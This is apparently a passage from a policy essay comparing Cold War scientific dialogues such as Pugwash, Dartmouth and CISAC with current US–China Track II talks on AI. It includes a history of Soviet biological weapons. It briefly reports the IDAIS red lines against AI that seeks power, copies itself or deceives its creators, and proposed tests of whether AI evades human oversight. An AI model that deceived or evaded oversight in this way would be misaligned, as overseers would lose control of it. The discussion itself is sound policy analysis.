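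Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, knew Velikhov well, and his claim is modest. But he cites no Soviet document for it, and his own account points to another influence. In the same month, the Soviet Union presented the United Nations with a draft treaty on anti-satellite weapons that drew heavily on a model treaty by Garwin and the physicist Kurt Gottfried, who had worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Moscow also stood to keep its lead if both sides stopped testing, because it had been testing its weapon since the 1960s and a new American one had yet to fly. CISAC probably gave a willing government some useful arguments.

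Credit for Gorbachev's decision not to copy Reagan's plan for missile defences in space is just as hard to assign. Von Hippel recalled in the Project Save the World interview that Garwin had talked with Velikhov at CISAC meetings about ways to defeat such defences. Sagdeev said that he and his colleagues used advice from Americans in a paper they prepared for Gorbachev. But Velikhov, Sagdeev and Kokoshin were also leading members of the Committee of Soviet Scientists, which dealt with the Federation of American Scientists, chaired by von Hippel.

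Doty is the clearest case of this overlap, since he belonged to all three channels as well as SADS. Kokoshin worked for one of Dartmouth's Soviet organisers, and Thomas Malone, the American academy official who proposed the talks in 1980, had attended the 1971 Dartmouth conference in Kiev. If a Soviet adviser changed his mind after several years of conversations with Doty, nobody could say with confidence which organisation was responsible.

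This overlap in membership makes it easy to credit the same success to all three channels. Closing any one of them would probably have done less damage than its record implies, because many of the same people would have kept meeting elsewhere. But someone like Doty could also bring the trust he had built in an older group to a new one, and CISAC may have reached difficult subjects sooner as a result.

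### Biological weapons: a test of dialogue

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for on-site inspections. Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their programme a few months before they signed, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Its former deputy director, Kenneth Alibek, estimated that it had some 40,000 employees, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

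Lederberg had advised the US government while it negotiated the convention, and in the mid-1980s he brought the subject to CISAC. A special group met in Moscow on 8–9 October 1986. One of its main subjects was a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military plant, which would have been evidence of a treaty violation. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

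A physician named Nikiforov, who had treated the victims, lectured for two hours and showed slides of the autopsies. He and an assistant then answered questions for another two hours, according to the National Academy of Sciences (1986). Lederberg wrote afterwards that he had "very little doubt" that they had described an epidemic of intestinal anthrax, which people get from eating infected meat. He thought it would be extremely imprudent for the US government to keep citing the outbreak as evidence of a violation.

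Lederberg was wrong about the outbreak. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused it. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had heard the Soviet explanation in Moscow shortly before Lederberg did, later led a team that found most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military plant. But Lederberg had not treated the doctors' story as proof that the Soviet Union was keeping to the treaty. He noted that they could not tell him what the plant was for, and he urged Washington to press for some form of inspection.

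Most of the Soviet delegates had little experience with biological weapons, and Ustinov told Lederberg that he had helped brief them about a week earlier. Some said they had first learned about Sverdlovsk while preparing for the meeting. This is plausible. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a programme so secret that probably only a few people on the military's own General Staff knew of it when its expansion was being planned.

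Some senior scientists knew a great deal, however. Leitenberg lists a small group at the top of the Soviet academy among those who kept the programme going. The October meeting took place at an academy institute whose director, Yuri Ovchinnikov, was abroad that week. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone else to win political support for the programme. A later director said the institute was one of five academy institutes chosen to carry out the government's secret decrees, though he described the work as biosecurity. The Defence Ministry's delegate said nothing at the meeting. The Americans could not reliably tell which of their hosts were ignorant and which were hiding what they knew.

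The talks became more technical. In April 1989 the political scientist John Steinbruner proposed limits on how much of a dangerous agent a country could keep. He measured quantities in ID50s, the dose that infects half the people exposed to it. For serious agents that do not spread easily from person to person, a country would have to disclose any stock above 10¹² doses and could not normally hold more than 10¹⁵. In October Colonel Rayevskiy, a Soviet military medical researcher, objected that the proposal would permit about 500 tons of anthrax, which he considered far too much. At the time, by Leitenberg's account, the Soviet Union had factories that could start producing biological agents within a year of an order, with a combined capacity of thousands of tons.

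The next day the Americans became the first foreigners to visit the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad. The request had gone up to the chief of the General Staff, and permission came at the last minute. The institute's director told them that it did no classified work, and they thought its laboratories comparatively primitive. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the secret programme's main institutes, also in Leningrad, defected to Britain later that month according to Leitenberg, or in March according to Zilinskas. Gorbachev continued to deny to Western leaders that the programme existed, but Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 under American pressure.

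Scientists could make progress on missile defence because the physics was open to both sides. As von Hippel remarked in 2021, "physics is not classified". An American could show a Soviet physicist how to defeat a missile defence, and the physicist could check the calculation himself. Scientists were badly misled about biological weapons because the facts they needed were secret. Lederberg could not find out what was inside a closed building in Sverdlovsk without access, records or a defector. Other American scientists did get this kind of access in 1986, when they set up seismic stations about 100 kilometres from the main Soviet nuclear test site and could take their own measurements.

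The biological talks introduced civilian Soviet scientists to the problem and produced practical ideas for inspecting a laboratory. But they also made a false story more convincing, because a doctor who had treated the victims told it in person. The talks would have weakened a true accusation if Washington had taken Lederberg's advice to stop mentioning the outbreak, but there is no sign that it did.

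### China, India and the present

CISAC began a dialogue with China in 1988 and one with India in 1998 or 1999 (the National Academies give both years). It kept the three dialogues separate instead of combining them into one large conference. The academies describe two sets of talks with China, one on nuclear arms control with people from the Chinese nuclear weapons establishment and one on cyber security and crisis management with military cyber institutes. The Indian talks cover nuclear safety, space and cyber security.

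It is hard to tell how active CISAC is now. In November 2026 the National Academies' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control* still listed it as in progress, with a director and unspecified amounts of funding from "public and private sponsors". The page's "recent topics" do not show current activity, because they had already appeared in a National Academies description from January 2017. Von Hippel said in July 2021 that the American and Russian academies still met regularly, and Sagdeev added that Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms control negotiator, was running some of the sessions.

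There seems to be no public record of a CISAC dialogue meeting in 2025 or 2026, or of who paid for CISAC's work in those years. The academies do not list artificial intelligence among the subjects of any of the three dialogues. The closest subject is cyber security, which all three cover.

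## How AI dialogues use the three models

People who advise AI dialogues usually cite Pugwash as the precedent, but some look more like CISAC or Dartmouth dialogues. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows AI safety in China, counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West on the subject, as the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (2026).

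### Which precedents people cite

In October 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers by Guest, Aird and Heide. They looked for past events that had brought together people from hostile countries to reduce the risks of a powerful technology. They chose Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and a series of AI ethics workshops that began in 2019, and concentrated on Pugwash because it seemed the most relevant and had an especially rich literature. Their appendix lists cases they considered and left out, including US–China talks on nuclear security and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but not Dartmouth or CISAC.

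CISAC fits their criteria better than Asilomar, where only five participants came from the Soviet Union. Historians have written far more about Pugwash than about Dartmouth or CISAC, which probably explains the omission better than the merits of the channels do.

Guest and colleagues draw practical lessons from Pugwash. Cyrus Eaton's funding damaged the conferences' credibility in the United States, so they advise organisers to take money from foundations that have neither strong party ties nor a reputation as hawkish or dovish. They prefer participants with a technical background, because a technical question is more likely to have a right answer that people from rival countries can look for together. They recommend the Chatham House rule and suggest keeping some participants' names private. They note that President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash because it feared opponents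 would accuse it of dealing with Communist stooges.

They also favour inviting people from third countries, so that a meeting looks less like a contest between the United States and China. Pugwash's history gives this advice only limited support, since the American and Soviet scientists who met in Moscow in 1967 had found two-country talks more productive. Guest and colleagues also warn that a large meeting could easily feel tilted against China, because India is the only one of the ten countries producing the most AI research, besides China and the United States, that is not a clear American ally.

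They admit that a case from decades ago may no longer hold lessons, and that Chinese scientists played little part in Pugwash. But they think that China's relationship with the United States today is more like the Soviet Union's during the Cold War than like China's own in that period. They also expect Chinese participants, like Soviet participants before them, to have closer ties to their government than Americans do.

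Pugwash is again the main Cold War example in Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. Founders Pledge is a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations and has supported several US–China dialogues. The paper describes how talks on a nuclear test ban had stalled because the Soviets objected to foreign inspectors. Pugwash participants proposed "black box" seismic detectors that could distinguish earthquakes from secret tests. President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission credited Pugwash with a breakthrough, though the governments never used the boxes. The main text also discusses Israeli–Palestinian and US–Iranian talks, but not Dartmouth or CISAC.

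No organisers of an AI dialogue seem to have publicly named the Dartmouth Conferences or CISAC as a model. The introduction to Imbrie and Kania's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019) proposes measures for the United States, China and Russia without mentioning a Cold War dialogue. *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes adding AI safety to existing talks on cyber security and nuclear weapons. CISAC would be an obvious place to try this, since it has long discussed both subjects with Chinese experts.

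### IDAIS: scientists with a public message

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have the most in common with Pugwash, and in this case someone close to the meetings has made the comparison. Nathan Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the third meeting. His *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* begins with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and presents IDAIS as a similarly urgent exchange between rivals. It also credits Pugwash with influencing five arms control agreements, including the ABM Treaty, without mentioning how uncertain that influence is.

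IDAIS first met in England in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. In Beijing they agreed on "red lines" for AI, under which developers should not build systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction.

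At Venice they set out how governments might enforce those limits:

1. Experts set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability suggesting that a system is close to a red line.
2. A system below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
3. For a system above them, the developer must make a detailed case that the chance of harm is low. A government could require independent experts to approve that case before training or release continues.
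4. Monitoring goes on after release, because a system may behave differently once it interacts with users and other AI systems.

They also called for an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and for independent research funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

Founders Pledge thinks that joint statements like these can ease each side's fear that the other is trying to trick it into slowing down. The statements may also ask for more than governments will accept. The Venice scientists wanted "truly global governance" in the long run. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

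### Talks between two countries

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It links permanent institutions in two countries, as CISAC does, and returns to one subject year after year, as a Dartmouth task force does. Its participants include former officials and policy experts. The hosts have not drawn these comparisons themselves. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), the American participant R. David Edelman refers to US–Soviet talks during the Cold War but does not name a channel.

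Edelman and his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian of CISS, had just described their work on stage at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Edelman said the dialogue depended on mutual interest rather than trust. Participants can look for overlap between the two countries' policies, and their governments can disown anything they propose. His colleague Ryan Hass said progress was uneven and some meetings seemed to achieve nothing.

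The clearest result is a shared vocabulary. Founders Pledge reports that the dialogue has helped the two sides agree on what terms such as "autonomy" mean, which might help official negotiators. If one government calls a weapon autonomous when it picks its own targets, and the other uses the word only for a weapon that nobody can switch off, they could sign a ban and still disagree about which weapons it covers. But there is little public evidence that the dialogue has changed policy.

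A second two-country dialogue issued a joint document, which CISAC's rules did not allow. The National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR) and the China-U.S. Green Fund held their eighth round of talks on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. The delegates issued NCUSCR's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), with recommendations to both governments. They proposed that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres, and that the two sides work on compatible safety tests. The delegates also had trouble with vocabulary, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

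The delegates, who had experience of a two-country forum, also recommended a separate dialogue on how people might lose control of AI. They wanted leading AI companies and safety experts to take part, free from the pressures of the US–China relationship. Their proposal was rather like IDAIS, but included the companies.

### Athletes, writers and artists

NCUSCR and CISS also organise the annual U.S.-China People's Dialogue. Its early meetings resembled the first Dartmouth conference, though this comparison does not appear in NCUSCR's programme history. In 2023, 12 pairs of Americans and Chinese with similar occupations met in New York for two days of off-the-record discussion. The participants included the artist Cai Guo-qiang, the writer Peter Hessler and several business leaders. Topics the next year included food, tourism and marriage between Americans and Chinese. One session each year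 has been about AI.

The dialogue's format is changing, much as Dartmouth's did. In Los Angeles in November 2025, thirteen Americans and twelve Chinese held longer, structured discussions instead of the paired presentations. NCUSCR describes this format as closer to traditional Track II. The dialogue might improve relations in general, but a single session on AI leaves little time to work on a technical problem.

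Xiao Qian helped lead the 2025 meeting too. Like Paul Doty in the Cold War, she takes part in more than one dialogue. This overlap makes the system less robust than it would be if its 12 dialogues were independent. If the Chinese authorities told CISS to stop, at least two of the dialogues would lose their Chinese host.

### How close to government?

Guest and colleagues envision a meeting of mostly technical AI researchers, none representing a government. They would largely keep military uses of AI off the agenda, because discussing national security tends to make people treat the shared danger of accidents as a contest. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, by contrast, focuses on those military uses. Guest and colleagues still want well-connected participants, and they expect much of a dialogue's influence to come from the private conversations participants have back home.

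Founders Pledge prioritises access to policymakers. It does not recommend funding dialogues with no link to policymaking, and suggests scientific conferences for purely technical work. It wants organisers who can attract former officials, or even friends of a country's leaders, and who will brief governments afterwards. A good Track II dialogue may therefore have to work much like Track 1.5. In Founders Pledge's experience, a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, and it defends good hotels and business-class flights as ways to attract influential people.

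Founders Pledge bases part of its argument on Matthew Evangelista's work on the Soviet Union, where a leader persuaded by a few scientists could overrule powerful opponents. China's party-state took its structure from the Soviet one, so the same route to influence might exist there, though Founders Pledge calls this a major uncertainty.

Former officials may also have a better sense of what governments will accept. Kimmel asked seven Americans who had taken part in official US–China talks, and six people involved in unofficial ones or in AI safety, to rate 12 possible subjects for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two subjects, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost every subject. The sample was tiny and came largely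 from Kimmel's own contacts, but the difference is a reason for caution when participants in unofficial talks describe their prospects.

One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are full of Chinese intelligence officers. Founders Pledge sees an advantage in this because the officers' reports may get a reassuring message to the government faster than a diplomat could. The drawback of this access is that people who know their words will be reported have a reason to repeat the official line.

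On balance, the Cold War record supports Founders Pledge's position on access, provided that the scientists with access also have an argument they can check for themselves. On missile defence, the Soviet scientists' access to their leaders would have achieved little without such an argument.

### Could more talk have averted Biopreparat?

Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented the growth of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation. It cites Kenneth Alibek's testimony that Soviet officials saw American defensive research at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland, as a sign of a secret weapons programme. If American scientists had shown that the work was defensive, the Soviets might have felt less need for a programme of their own.

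The history counts against this idea, though it is reasonable. Pugwash held a conference on chemical and biological weapons in 1959, so scientists had a place to discuss the subject long before the Soviet expansion. By Alibek's account, his colleagues had "no doubt" about the American programme even though their spies might find no concrete evidence of it. Since their belief did not depend on evidence, conversation was unlikely to change it. Access to American laboratories might have done more, although no visit could rule out a hidden laboratory elsewhere.

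An exchange would also have needed Soviet scientists who knew about the programme. Few did, and one of them, Yuri Ovchinnikov, was promoting the programme. CISAC's 1986 meeting, where Joshua Lederberg accepted a false story, came more than a decade too late to test whether early contact could have prevented the expansion.

AI research is partly open, like the physics of missile defence, and partly secret, like the Soviet biological programme. A Chinese researcher can repeat a published American experiment on a model that anyone can download, but neither country can check what the other's companies or armed forces are doing with secret models.

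### Companies and their secrets

The nuclear analogy is weakest when applied to companies. Governments owned the missiles that Pugwash scientists discussed, so an agreement between two governments could limit them. As Edelman points out, the private sector invented modern AI, with help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it. Kimmel notes that much of the expertise is in company laboratories. Even if a scientist persuades a president, the president must still be willing and able to regulate the companies.

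Some organisers have begun to involve industry. In May 2026 an Alibaba research director joined three Chinese scholars on CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?*, whose subjects included what industry can contribute to Track II. But company employees know commercial secrets, and their employers compete with one another as well as with companies abroad.

Technical conversation about AI is also riskier than it was about missile defence. An American could explain why missile defence was futile without teaching a Soviet physicist to build a better warhead, but methods that make AI safer often also make it more useful. Imbrie and Kania warn that cooperation on safety could help a rival deploy reliable military systems sooner. Guest and colleagues think a dialogue adds little danger, since researchers already publish papers and speak at conferences. Still, IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*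 recommends subjects unlikely to reveal much, such as regulation, red lines, possible routes to a catastrophe, and tests for whether an AI system could evade human oversight.

This caution conflicts with one of the main reasons Founders Pledge gives for holding dialogues. It hopes that rivals will learn more about each other's abilities and stop preparing for imaginary threats, but IAPS treats the accidental disclosure of those abilities as a danger. Participants can partly avoid the conflict by discussing how they test a system without revealing the results, though this gives the other side less reassurance.

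### The governments start talking

Unofficial talks are still needed when governments are meeting officially. CISAC and the Dartmouth task forces did much of their work while American and Soviet negotiators were also meeting. But official talks between the US and China on AI have been unreliable. The two governments held one round in May 2024, under President Biden. Hass called it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Later that year they agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. They then held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

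Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said talks might begin within eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. By July the two sides were planning to meet in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

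During Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November, but it is unclear whether it did.

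Unofficial talks may have contributed to the incident channel. Xiao Qian had publicly proposed one in May, but Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, made a similar proposal that month. At Venice, the IDAIS scientists had also called for incident reporting, and American officials suggested their own alert system before the summit. Because so many people recommended the same thing, the channel can't be credited to any single dialogue.

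Stan points out that the White House did not say what counts as an incident when it announced the channel. A line also doesn't guarantee an answer. Kimmel recalls that in 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary on an existing crisis line. Unofficial contacts may have worked better in 2020, when some Chinese officers feared an American attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker told Founders Pledge that the Chinese first raised this fear through unofficial dialogues. The Pentagon learned of it, and General Mark Milley called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. The account of the dialogues' role comes from one anonymous interview, but it suggests a good reason to continue them alongside an official line.

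Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without one (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It would also be difficult to verify, because no instrument comparable to the radiation detector in the 1989 Black Sea experiment can show from a distance whether a person or a computer ordered a strike.

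Trump and Xi left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
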